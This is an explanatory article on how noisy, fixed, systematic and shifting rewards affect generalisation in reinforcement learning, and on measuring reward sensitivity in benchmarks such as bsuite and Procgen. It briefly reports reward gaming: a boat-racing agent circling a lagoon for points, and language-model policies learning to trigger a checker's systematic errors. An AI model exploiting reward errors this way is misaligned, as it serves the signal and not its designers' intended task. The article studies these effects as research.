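# Sensitivity to reward fluctuations and generalisation in reinforcement learning

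## What reward fluctuations are and how they could harm generalisation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Two problems recur in research on it. First, rewards come from sensors, human judges or checking programs, all of which make errors, so an agent often learns from rewards that differ from those its designers intended. Second, an agent that does well in the situations it trained on may do badly in slightly different ones. These problems may be linked, because what an agent learns by fitting errors in its rewards may not hold in other situations.

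### From one maze to a family of mazes

In a simple example, an agent starts in one corner of a small grid maze and moves one square at a time, receiving a reward of −0.01 for each step and a further 1 at the exit. Its state is the square it stands on. Its policy gives the probability of each possible move in every state, and in current systems it usually comes from a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, so reaching the exit in 10 steps returns 0.90 and reaching it in 30 returns 0.70. Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ just below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The value function is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect from a given state, which in the maze is high near the exit and low in dead ends.

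Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. An agent can miss this policy if it stops trying alternatives too early. Once it has found one way out, it can keep using that route or risk a worse run by trying a corridor it has never entered. Exploration means choosing actions to learn about the environment, not only to collect reward. The simplest method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Another method, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus to the training objective for keeping the policy's choices random.

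Training and testing an agent on a single maze cannot show whether it has learned to solve mazes or has learned one list of turns. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a contextual Markov decision process, a family of environments with one extra variable, the context. The context is a random seed or a list of parameters that stays constant within an episode and determines the layout, the appearance, the starting point and possibly the reward. Each context gives one level. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated arcade games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. Good generalisation means a high return on held-out levels, which are levels from the same family that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is the drop in return from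 training levels to held-out levels.

Such a drop can occur without any error in the reward. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained in one fixed environment with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agent's return rose steadily in that environment but stayed low on unseen levels. A poor result on new levels is therefore not by itself evidence that noisy rewards caused it.

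### Four kinds of fluctuation

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward, which the designers intend, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A fluctuation is a mismatch between the two, or a change in the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) lists ordinary causes: a robot's sensors respond to temperature and lighting, human instructors disagree, and an attacker may tamper with the signal. Whether and where an error recurs matters more for generalisation than its cause.

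Fresh noise is error that takes a new value at each visit. The sensor at the maze exit gives a reward of 1.3 today, 0.8 on the next run and 0.9 on the one after, and the readings average out to the true 1.0. Fixed noise repeats whenever the same level, state or question returns. The sensor in maze 17 always gives 1.3 and the one in maze 18 always gives 0.8, with no pattern from maze to maze, so even a thousand visits to maze 17 will not reveal the error. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) tests its algorithm against both: Gaussian noise that differs at every reward query, and a bump in the reward around one set of actions that is identical on every query. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar distinction for robot control, between noise that enters at every time step and parameters,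 such as a robot's mass, that stay constant within an environment. However, they studied sensors, motors and physics rather than rewards.

Fixed noise is easy to overlook in simulators. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) pointed out in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that a typical simulator is a deterministic program whose only noise comes from the random seed. They argued that memorisation is inevitable with one seed and enough data.

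Systematic error depends on some feature of the situation or the agent's behaviour, so it recurs in levels the agent has never seen. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent collected high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race. Systematic error also occurs in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on answers that an automatic checker marks right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a checker's error systematic if a feature of the answer, such as a particular word or layout, triggers it. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors, but it cannot learn to do this with random errors.

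Reward shift is a lasting change in the reward function, either during training or between training and use. For example, the designers might move the prize from the north exit to the south exit. Feedback from real users may combine shift with other errors. *RLNVR* (2025) argues that such feedback often has systematic biases and changes over time, whereas most methods assume either zero-mean noise or adversarial noise within known bounds.

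The boundaries are not always clear. Wrong answer keys on scattered training questions are fixed noise, since the key is the same each time a question is repeated. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, the wrong keys came from the base model's own mistakes, so they matched answers it already tended to give. The model received 149% more reward in training than it did on clean data, but its test accuracy was worse.

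### Which fluctuations leave the best policy unchanged

A fluctuation does not change the best policy if that policy still has the highest expected return. Zero-mean noise drawn anew for each reward meets this condition if it is independent of what the agent does, because it adds zero on average to every policy's return.

What the noise costs is data. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, worked this out for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions followed by high returns. Under reward noise of variance σ², its estimate of the direction of improvement stays correct on average, and the variance of that estimate grows by at most

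σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of episodes behind the estimate, and W² is the expected value of the largest squared gradient of the policy's log-probabilities along an episode. Doubling the episodes halves the bound on the extra variance. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the same arithmetic when they replace single readings with an estimate: the mean of N independent readings has 1/N of the variance of one. *ReDit* (2025) carries the result over to language models that receive a single 0 or 1 for a whole answer. Being right on average is no guarantee about a finite run, of course, and a short or very noisy one can still end at a poor policy.

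Some errors with a non-zero mean are harmless too. Suppose a checker passes a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and fails a right one with probability ρ⁻, and that nothing else about the answer affects these rates. Gupta and Joshi give the expected reward as

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Right answers earn more as long as the two rates sum to less than 1. At exactly 1 the averages are equal, and above 1 wrong answers earn more. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent that knows the error rates can correct its rewards and still converge on the optimal policy, but the bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)², about two in this case. The constant ρ⁺ doesn't change which answer is best here because each answer receives exactly one reward. In a maze that ends at the exit,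 a constant bonus on every step could give the agent more reward for taking longer to leave.

Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains briefly. It gives each state s a potential P(s) and adds γP(s′) − P(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added on one step and cancelled on the next, so only the first and last states' potentials contribute to the return. The first contribution is the same for every policy, and the last approaches zero over a long horizon if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In the maze, a bonus for stepping nearer the exit is safe if stepping away brings a matching penalty, because the agent then cannot raise its return by walking in circles, whereas the boat's targets gave reward on every lap with no such penalty.

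*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues. Without further assumptions about the environment, a change to the transition rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if it is potential shaping, up to positive rescaling and a constant. A reward error that depends on a keyword or a lagoon will rarely have that form, so it can change which policies are optimal.

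Systematic error can therefore change which policy is best, and more data of the same kind does not correct this. Timor and colleagues split the expected squared error of the REINFORCE estimate into a variance term, which shrinks as 1/K, and a bias term, which does not depend on K. Everitt and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which any observed reward could correspond to any true reward. Every policy's worst-case regret, the true reward it loses relative to the best policy in hindsight, is then at least half that of the worst policy. The theorem shows that robustness always depends on some assumption about how errors arise, although nobody expects real errors to be this unconstrained. Reward shift also usually changes the best policy, because it changes the task. Whether fixed noise does so depends on whether the agent can tell levels apart.

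### Two routes with fixed errors

Suppose every level in a family of mazes has two routes. Route A has a true reward of 1.0 and route B has a true reward of 0.8. Each level adds a fixed error to each route's reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries both routes in each training level, averages the rewards for each route, and from then on takes the route with the higher average.

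After n levels, the average error on each route has variance 1/n, so the observed advantage of A over B has mean 0.2 and variance 2/n. The agent wrongly prefers B when that advantage is negative, which happens when a standard normal variable falls below −0.2/√(2/n). The probability of this is about 44% after one level, where the threshold is −0.14, and about 8% after 100 levels, where it is −1.41.

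| Training levels | Averaging agent: chance of preferring B | Averaging agent, with a further 0.3 on B in every level | Memorising agent: expected share of training levels where it takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 53% | 44% |
| 10 | 33% | 59% | 44% |
| 100 | 8% | 76% | 44% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 99% | 44% |

With fixed noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the number of levels, not the number of runs, so even a million runs in a single maze would leave it at 44%. If the noise were new on each run, 100 runs along each route of that maze would lower it to the same 8%.

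Now suppose the network can tell the levels apart, for example by the colour of the walls, and has enough capacity to store a choice for each. It takes whichever route gave more reward in that level, which is B in about 44% of levels, however many levels there are. Its average observed reward in training is about 1.47, because it always gets the larger of two noisy rewards, while the averaging agent with 100 levels gets about 1.00. But the memorising agent's average true reward is lower, at 0.91 compared with 0.98 for the averaging agent.

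The memorising agent's choice in a new maze depends on how its network interpolates between the levels it has memorised. If it copies the choice from the most similar training level, it will take B about 44% of the time there too, and having 100 levels will not have helped. If it falls back on what the levels have in common, it may do as well as the averaging agent. Real networks presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the number of training levels seems to affect where. Zhang and colleagues found that agents easily memorised randomised rewards with one training seed but had much more trouble with 100.

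The column that adds a further 0.3 to route B represents systematic error. B now looks better on average, 1.1 against 1.0, so a larger training set makes the wrong choice more likely. A would still be ahead in the long run if the systematic error were below 0.2.

### Before and after training ends

In the tests that Kirk and colleagues survey, the agent gets no further training on the held-out levels. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses the same set-up and rules out fine-tuning or adaptation. In the simplest version, the trained policy maps observations to actions and does not receive the reward as an input, so fluctuations can harm the agent only through what it learned beforehand. A faulty sensor at the exit of a held-out maze can distort the recorded score, but it cannot change the agent's actions.

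The agent also cannot detect a reward shift that comes after training unless something it can observe indicates the change. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies between levels, the policy often needs some indication of the goal. They catalogued 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation. Twenty varied the reward, and all 20 also varied something else.

Reward fluctuations can mislead an agent again during use if it is still adapting. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as a rule that chooses actions based on its whole history, including the rewards it has observed. A network with memory can work this way within one episode, and an agent that keeps updating its weights does so over many episodes. One misleading reward in a new maze can then change everything the agent does afterwards.

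### Three claims

The suspected link between reward fluctuations and generalisation breaks up into three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that fluctuations in training worsen performance on held-out levels. A direct test trains otherwise identical agents with and without the disturbance and scores both by the true reward on new levels. The two routes make the claim plausible for fixed noise and systematic error. It is less plausible for fresh noise, because the errors should average out with enough data, and some researchers even expect such noise to help. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to the rewards to make the agent's choices more varied. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that agents trained on corrected noisy rewards sometimes outscored agents trained on the true ones, and conjectured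 that the noise had increased exploration.

Another claim is that more sensitive agents generalise worse. Reward sensitivity here means how much a trained agent's performance on the true reward changes when someone disturbs the reward during training. Testing the claim requires measuring sensitivity and generalisation in the same set of agents. The claim could be true even if noise doesn't cause the poor generalisation, because a network with a strong tendency to memorise might be sensitive and generalise badly even if its original rewards had no noise. The claim could also be false even if noise harms generalisation, as long as it harms all agents about equally.

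The remaining claim is that exploration reduces sensitivity to reward fluctuations. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exploring parts of a training level off the best route can prepare an agent for levels where those parts matter. Their method steers the agent towards epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and away from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data would not remove. Their argument supports better generalisation, but does not by itself show that exploration reduces reward sensitivity. In the maze, exploration supplies more readings of each route, which helps to average out fresh noise. Under fixed noise, extra readings in the same level repeat the same error, so exploration would have to help some other way, perhaps by giving the network more varied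 states to fit. If the reward is systematically wrong, exploration could make the problem worse, since a boat that searches more widely is also more likely to find the lagoon.

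## How reward sensitivity and generalisation are measured

To test whether agents that are more sensitive to reward errors also generalise worse, researchers need to measure both properties. They do this by comparing returns, but returns also depend on the algorithm's settings, chance and how the agent picks its actions during the test.

### The noise-strength curve

A basic test of reward sensitivity starts with one kind of disturbance, such as zero-mean Gaussian noise, and several strengths of it, including zero. The researcher trains a new agent from scratch at each strength, then removes the disturbance and measures the agent's average return on the true reward. Repeating this with several random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices, gives a mean and a spread at each strength. If J(σ) is the mean true return after training with noise of standard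 deviation σ, the sensitivity at that strength is

J(0) − J(σ)

A plot of J(σ) against σ is more informative than any single value, because performance may hold up under mild noise and then collapse.

The reward collected during noisy training is a poor substitute for J(σ) because it mixes the noise with the agent's performance. *MDP Playground* (2019), a testbed of small artificial environments, plots training reward and evaluation runs separately. Performance fell gradually as the noise increased, and agents still made progress when the reward noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward scale.

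The strength of other disturbances is measured differently. For rewards with only a few possible values, Wang and colleagues used a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that each true reward appears as each of the others. They summarised the matrix in a weight that rises with the error rates. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a radius that limits how far the reward may move from the original. It scores policies on the environment's original reward over 100 episodes.

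The curve describes a training procedure, not a finished policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses this when discussing the Robust Gymnasium benchmark, in which PPO controlled a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. The benchmark's sensor-noise tests disturb a policy after training, whereas its reward test compares policies that were trained differently. Policies trained with reward noise of 0.10 or 0.15 beat the baseline when tested without noise, so their sensitivity as defined above was negative. The benefit was smaller at 0.15, but two noise levels are not enough to show where it ends.

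Measured sensitivity can also depend on the environment. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained agents with reward models, which are networks that predict the reward from feedback, at several noise levels with three seeds per level. The agents often still performed well when the reward models were much less accurate. But the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah seemed less affected than Swimmer, so a sensitivity measured on one robot may not apply to another.

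### The Behaviour Suite

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) standardised the noise test. The suite, bsuite, is a collection of small diagnostic problems. Five are basic: choosing among options with fixed payoffs, classifying handwritten digits for a reward of 1 or −1, catching falling blocks, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The noise experiment repeats these five with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, using four seeds at each level.

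Each run lasts 10,000 episodes, over which the software records the agent's average regret, the return it loses relative to an optimal policy. The score rescales this regret so that a random agent gets 0 and an optimal agent gets 1. An agent with a quarter of the random agent's regret therefore scores 0.75. Because the average includes the earliest episodes, the score measures learning speed as well as final performance, so an agent slowed down by noise loses points even if it ends up with the best policy.

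A companion experiment multiplies the rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, again with four seeds each. The best policy is the same at every scale, so any systematic drop in score must come from how the algorithm handles large or small numbers.

Osband and colleagues tested DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value, and found that it did quite well on both noise and scale. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks and uses their uncertainty to direct exploration, scored far higher on the exploration problems but about the same elsewhere. These results are only weak evidence that better exploration need not reduce sensitivity to noise. The five problems are simple, and DQN had already done well on them, which left little room for improvement.

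The suite also contains deep sea, a grid in which the agent gets the main reward only by moving right at every one of N steps. Random choices succeed with probability 2^−N. A stochastic version adds reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 and also makes the movements random, so a worse result could come from either change. None of these noise tests uses held-out levels. Osband and colleagues define generalisation as learning efficiently from the data an agent collects, which differs from doing well on new levels.

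### The generalisation gap and the Procgen protocol

Written as a formula, the generalisation gap is

mean return on training levels − mean return on held-out levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured overfitting in CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a coin at the end of each level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. They ran the whole experiment five times with new training sets each time, so the result did not depend on a single selection of levels.

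CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommended 25 million training steps on the standard 200 levels for the easy version of these games. For the hard version, they used 200 million steps on 500 levels. They tested agents on the full range of levels, which can include a training level by chance. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) excludes the training levels from the test, which should make little difference to the score when the generator can produce billions of levels.

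Because the games pay out on different scales, researchers usually convert each return R to a normalised return before averaging across games:

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are published constants for each game. In heist, where they are 3.5 and 10, a return of 6.75 becomes 0.5.

### How noise can shrink the gap

Combining the two measurements by adding reward noise to Procgen and checking whether the gap grows can mislead, as the invented numbers below show. All returns use the true reward, and a random policy would score 1.0 on either set of levels.

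| Noise in training | Return on training levels | Return on held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Moderate | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Extreme | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The gap between training and held-out performance can shrink with each increase in reward noise, even as held-out performance gets worse. Under extreme noise, the gap is zero because the agent has learned nothing and performs equally poorly in both settings. Small gaps can also accompany poor performance without noise. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some Procgen gaps were small only because training and test returns were both poor.

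Subtracting the random policy's score from the training and held-out returns helps show whether noise harms learning or generalisation. Without noise, the agent keeps 63% of its advantage over random on new levels (5.0 of 8.0 points), compared with 64% under moderate noise and 67% under strong noise. In this example, noise makes the agent learn less, but what it learns carries over about as well as before. Memorised reward errors would be a more plausible explanation if training returns stayed near 9.0 while held-out returns fell.

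### Random policies and greedy actions

Experiments rarely report what a random policy would score on the same levels. Keshari (2026) measured this score for eight Procgen games in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*. The experiments in this September preprint added no reward noise, so they address only generalisation. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO agents (two network designs with three seeds each) on 200 levels for 8 million steps. The agents and a random policy then played the same draws of training levels and of 100 held-out levels.

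Keshari also tested every agent under two rules for choosing actions. Sampling draws actions according to the policy's probabilities, as in training, while greedy selection always takes the most probable action.

| Game | Random floor, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
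| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

In miner, the sampled policy scored about five times the floor, while the greedy policy, using the same network weights, scored below the floor in all six runs. In fruitbot, the greedy policy did better than the sampled policy in all six runs, so no general correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

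A greedy policy can do worse than random play if it repeats a mistake. For example, an agent in a dead end that slightly prefers to push against the wall will keep pushing until time runs out if it acts greedily, but will eventually do something else if it samples its actions. Keshari also considered whether duplicate actions could explain the low greedy scores. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects in some games. In miner, all three leftward moves do the same thing, so a policy can favour going left overall even though its single most probable action is something else. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, but this did not raise the greedy scores in miner or heist above the floor. That makes repeated mistakes the more likely explanation, though Keshari did not isolate the cause.

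The reward for a Heist level is either 0 or 10. The sampled policy completed about 29% of the held-out levels, random play about 32% and the greedy policy about 5%. The difference between the sampled policy and random play was well within the statistical uncertainty, but the data were too imprecise to show that the two were equivalent. The greedy policy's gap of 0.71 means very little here, because its returns on both sets of levels were below the floor.

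In longer heist runs of 25 million steps, the sampled policy reached 6.94 on the training levels, against a floor of 3.54, but only 3.00 on held-out levels, against a floor of 3.15. These agents had clearly learned something about their training levels, with no measurable benefit on new ones. A larger gap can also accompany better generalisation. In starpilot, the sampled policy's generalisation gap went from −0.23 to 2.11 in the longer runs, while its held-out return rose from 18.35 to 27.87. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain all of the change.

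The rule for choosing actions could especially bias tests of exploration. Greedy testing pushed agents below the floor only in games where their policies had remained fairly random, and entropy regularisation encourages such randomness. A study of entropy regularisation might therefore reach opposite conclusions under the two rules.

Keshari also checked the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven evaluated agents on held-out levels, and all 11 sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, the class that includes PPO. Nine of them did so without an explicit choice in the evaluation code. Six reported a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. But all 11 evaluated agents the same way on training and held-out levels, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. In the exploration method of Jiang, Kolter and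 Raileanu, also among the 12, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value but acts at random 5% of the time.

The preprint is by one independent researcher and covers six runs per game, half of the Procgen games and one algorithm. Its agents trained for about a third of the usual 25 million steps, without the usual rescaling of rewards, and their mean normalised score on held-out levels was only 0.19. Better-trained agents might show smaller differences between sampled and greedy actions. Keshari also chose the final statistical plan after seeing a first analysis of the same agents. But the heist results persisted in the longer runs, and the miner result is too large and consistent to be a statistical accident. Measuring the floor takes minutes, and the case for reporting it and the action rule does not depend on the exact figures.

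The baseline R_min is also low, because it comes from a policy trained without seeing the screen. The agents trained for 8 million steps still had normalised held-out scores of 0.14 or less in coinrun, dodgeball, bigfish and bossfight.

### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the step size, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure an algorithm's dependence on them as

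(mean score with the best setting for each environment) − (mean score with the best single setting for all environments)

Hyperparameter sensitivity is the gain in mean score from tuning each environment separately instead of using the best single setting for all of them. The calculation does not involve disturbed rewards. Scores in each environment are first rescaled by the 5th and 95th percentiles of observed performance. Suppose, with invented scores, that one setting gets 0.9 in environment A and 0.5 in B, and another gets 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning separately gives a mean of 0.85 and the best single setting gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

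Poor tuning can look like reward sensitivity. In REINFORCE, multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect on updates as multiplying the step size by 100, and an algorithm might fail Osband and colleagues' reward-scale test for this reason alone. When they compared optimisers for DQN, plain gradient descent did particularly badly on problems of scale or generalisation. They suspected that it was more sensitive to the step size than methods that adapt their steps. Noisy rewards also make updates more variable, so a smaller step size may work better. If the researcher tunes the settings on clean rewards and keeps them for every noise strength, part of the fall in performance may come from an unsuitable step size.

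An entropy bonus, used to encourage exploration, has a fixed size. If rewards shrink to a hundredth of their original size, the bonus becomes 100 times larger relative to them. An apparent effect of exploration on reward sensitivity may therefore be due to the change in the bonus's relative weight.

Rescaling inside the algorithm does not necessarily solve this. Adkins and colleagues tested 625 settings of PPO and several variants on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each. Some variants normalise the advantage, the estimated benefit of an action over the policy's average, partly so that reward size matters less. These variants all performed better than plain PPO when tuned for each robot, but they were more sensitive to hyperparameters. The safest way to obtain a noise-strength curve is probably to retune every algorithm at each strength, with the same number of trials each time, and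 to publish the untuned curve as well.

### Variation between seeds

Runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained the same agent with 40 seeds on each of five robot-control tasks, chosen because their results varied most. In the walker task, a few runs never learned to walk and accounted for much of the variation. Pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experience had almost uncorrelated scores, so bad starting weights were not the cause. In failed runs, the network's outputs were so large that the actions stuck at their limits and the learning signal nearly vanished. Fixes aimed mainly at this problem cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three.

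With few seeds, such failures can be mistaken for an effect of noise. If 10% of runs fail regardless of the reward, an experiment with five seeds per noise strength has a 41% chance of at least one failure at a given strength. A failed run that scores nothing lowers the mean at that strength by a fifth. In one comparison with 10 seeds, Bjorck and colleagues reported a mean of 769 and a standard deviation of 350 for the unmodified walker agent. With that much spread and five seeds per strength, the standard error of the difference between two noise strengths would be about 220, so a drop of 400 would not be clearly distinguishable from chance.

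In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned from labels that indicated which of two behaviours was better, and between 10% and 40% of the labels were wrong. In Sweep Into, a simulated robot-arm task, one algorithm's mean return under a type of error called Magnitude Hybrid was 612 with 10% wrong labels, 992 with 20%, 53 with 30% and 75 with 40%. The increase between 10% and 20% could easily be chance, because the standard deviation at 20% was 1,167, larger than the mean. The drop at 30% is harder to attribute to chance, because the standard deviation there was only 14.

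The choice of test levels adds more variation. Keshari compared the two network designs on heist after the longer training, using three random draws of held-out levels. With the same trained agents, the p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference would be called significant depended on the draw.

Some writers use "robustness" for several of these properties at once. *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) studies robustness through reliability across runs and sensitivity to hyperparameters, arguing that generalisation requires robustness and is hard to measure directly. But an agent can perform reliably across runs without generalising. Keshari's longer heist runs gave consistent results, with standard errors of only 0.14 on training levels and 0.20 on held-out levels, yet they did not beat random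 play on the held-out levels.

### A design that would test the link

A direct test would vary the strength of the reward noise, the number of training levels and the exploration method. For every combination, it would report the true return on training levels and on held-out levels, with the return of a random policy on each for comparison. Experiments that randomise rewards while varying the number of training levels already provide some of these data.

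One version of the experiment might use no noise, three strengths of fresh noise and three of fixed noise, with four training set sizes and three exploration methods. That makes 84 cells, or 840 runs with 10 seeds each. Cobbe and colleagues put an easy Procgen run at about 3 GPU-hours, so the experiment would take roughly 2,500 GPU-hours per game before any tuning. A game with several competing rewards would be a better choice than CoinRun, where an error in the coin's value would not change what the agent should do unless it made the value negative.

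Comparing returns on held-out levels across noise strengths, while keeping the other two factors constant, would show whether the noise harms performance there. If the harm comes from memorised errors, fixed noise should do more harm than fresh noise of the same strength, even when returns on the training levels are similar. The harm should also shrink with more training levels if they lead the network to average the errors, as in the two-route example.

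It is harder to establish whether more sensitive agents generalise worse. Three exploration methods would give only three points to compare, so the study would need many different agents. It would also have to allow for competence. An agent that never learns has a sensitivity of zero and a gap of zero, while a capable agent usually has some of each, so the two could be correlated for that reason alone. Comparing agents with similar clean training returns, or using held-out return in place of the gap, would reduce this problem. Sensitivity and the gap should also be measured on separate seeds, because both depend on the clean training return and a lucky set of clean runs would raise both.

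The effect of exploration on reward sensitivity is the difference between how much held-out return the ordinary agent and the exploring agent lose as noise increases. For example, if stronger noise lowers the ordinary agent's return from 6 to 4 and the exploring agent's from 7 to 5, exploration has improved generalisation at both noise strengths. It has not reduced reward sensitivity, because both agents lost 2. If the exploring agent's return had fallen only from 7 to 6, exploration would also have reduced reward sensitivity.

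## Experiments that randomise the reward during training

A researcher can test whether an agent can memorise errors in its rewards by adding errors that follow no pattern from one level to the next. An agent that still collects most of the false reward in training must have learned the errors level by level. Earlier research had tested image classifiers in the same way by giving training images random labels, and large networks memorised the labels. In 2018 two groups adapted the test to reinforcement learning, both using fixed noise.

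### False rewards for balancing and throwing

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau ran one version on Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step. They divided the pole's angle into three equal bins. With probability p, a bin received a multiplier, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, that applied to every reward the agent earned in that bin. For example, a multiplier of −0.6 turned the usual reward of 1 into a penalty of 0.6. The multipliers were fixed for each random seed, which here determines the starting state, but differed between seeds.

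The researchers trained agents on 1 or 100 seeds, with p set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and averaged five runs of each setting. They scored the agents on the original reward, using 100 separate test seeds. With one training seed, the agents learned the false reward, most visibly when p was 0.5 or 1. With 100 seeds, they learned the true reward except at p = 1, where performance collapsed. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no table of scores.

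The collapse at p = 1 follows from the design. The false multipliers average zero, so a bin's average multiplier over many seeds is 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the agent receives half the true reward on average, which leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that treats all seeds alike. At p = 1 the average reward is zero in every bin, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attributed the protection that 100 seeds gave to the network's limited capacity. That seems doubtful for Cartpole, because a network of the size they describe has roughly 270,000 weights, and 100 seeds involve at most 300 multipliers. A more likely explanation is that the network's inputs did not identify the seed. They were only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and runs from different seeds soon pass through similar states. The same state then earns different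 rewards in different runs, and the best the network can do is predict their average.

The results for small p are also weaker than they look. With three bins and p = 0.1, a seed has a 73% chance of having no false multiplier. Most single-seed runs at that setting therefore probably used the true reward throughout, so their success is weak evidence that agents can ignore errors.

The researchers themselves pointed out a further weakness of Cartpole. Any policy that finds some positive reward and prolongs the episode to collect more of it will also do well on the original task. Even at p = 1, at least one of the three multipliers is positive for seven seeds in eight. An agent can therefore memorise a false reward and still balance the pole, so a good score on the original reward does not show that it learned the true one.

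Thrower, in which a simulated robot arm throws a ball into a box, partly avoids this problem because the arm has to hit a particular target. Agents trained with PPO again memorised the false reward easily with one seed and had much more difficulty with 100. Results also varied more with one seed. But the number of seeds matters even when the reward is correct: agents trained on one seed averaged −101 on the test seeds, compared with −50 for agents trained on 100. Part of the difference between 1 and 100 seeds is therefore ordinary overfitting to a single target position. The researchers also warned against comparing Thrower scores between values of p, because the multipliers change what a random policy earns. The scores therefore can't be used to show how performance changes with the strength of the noise.

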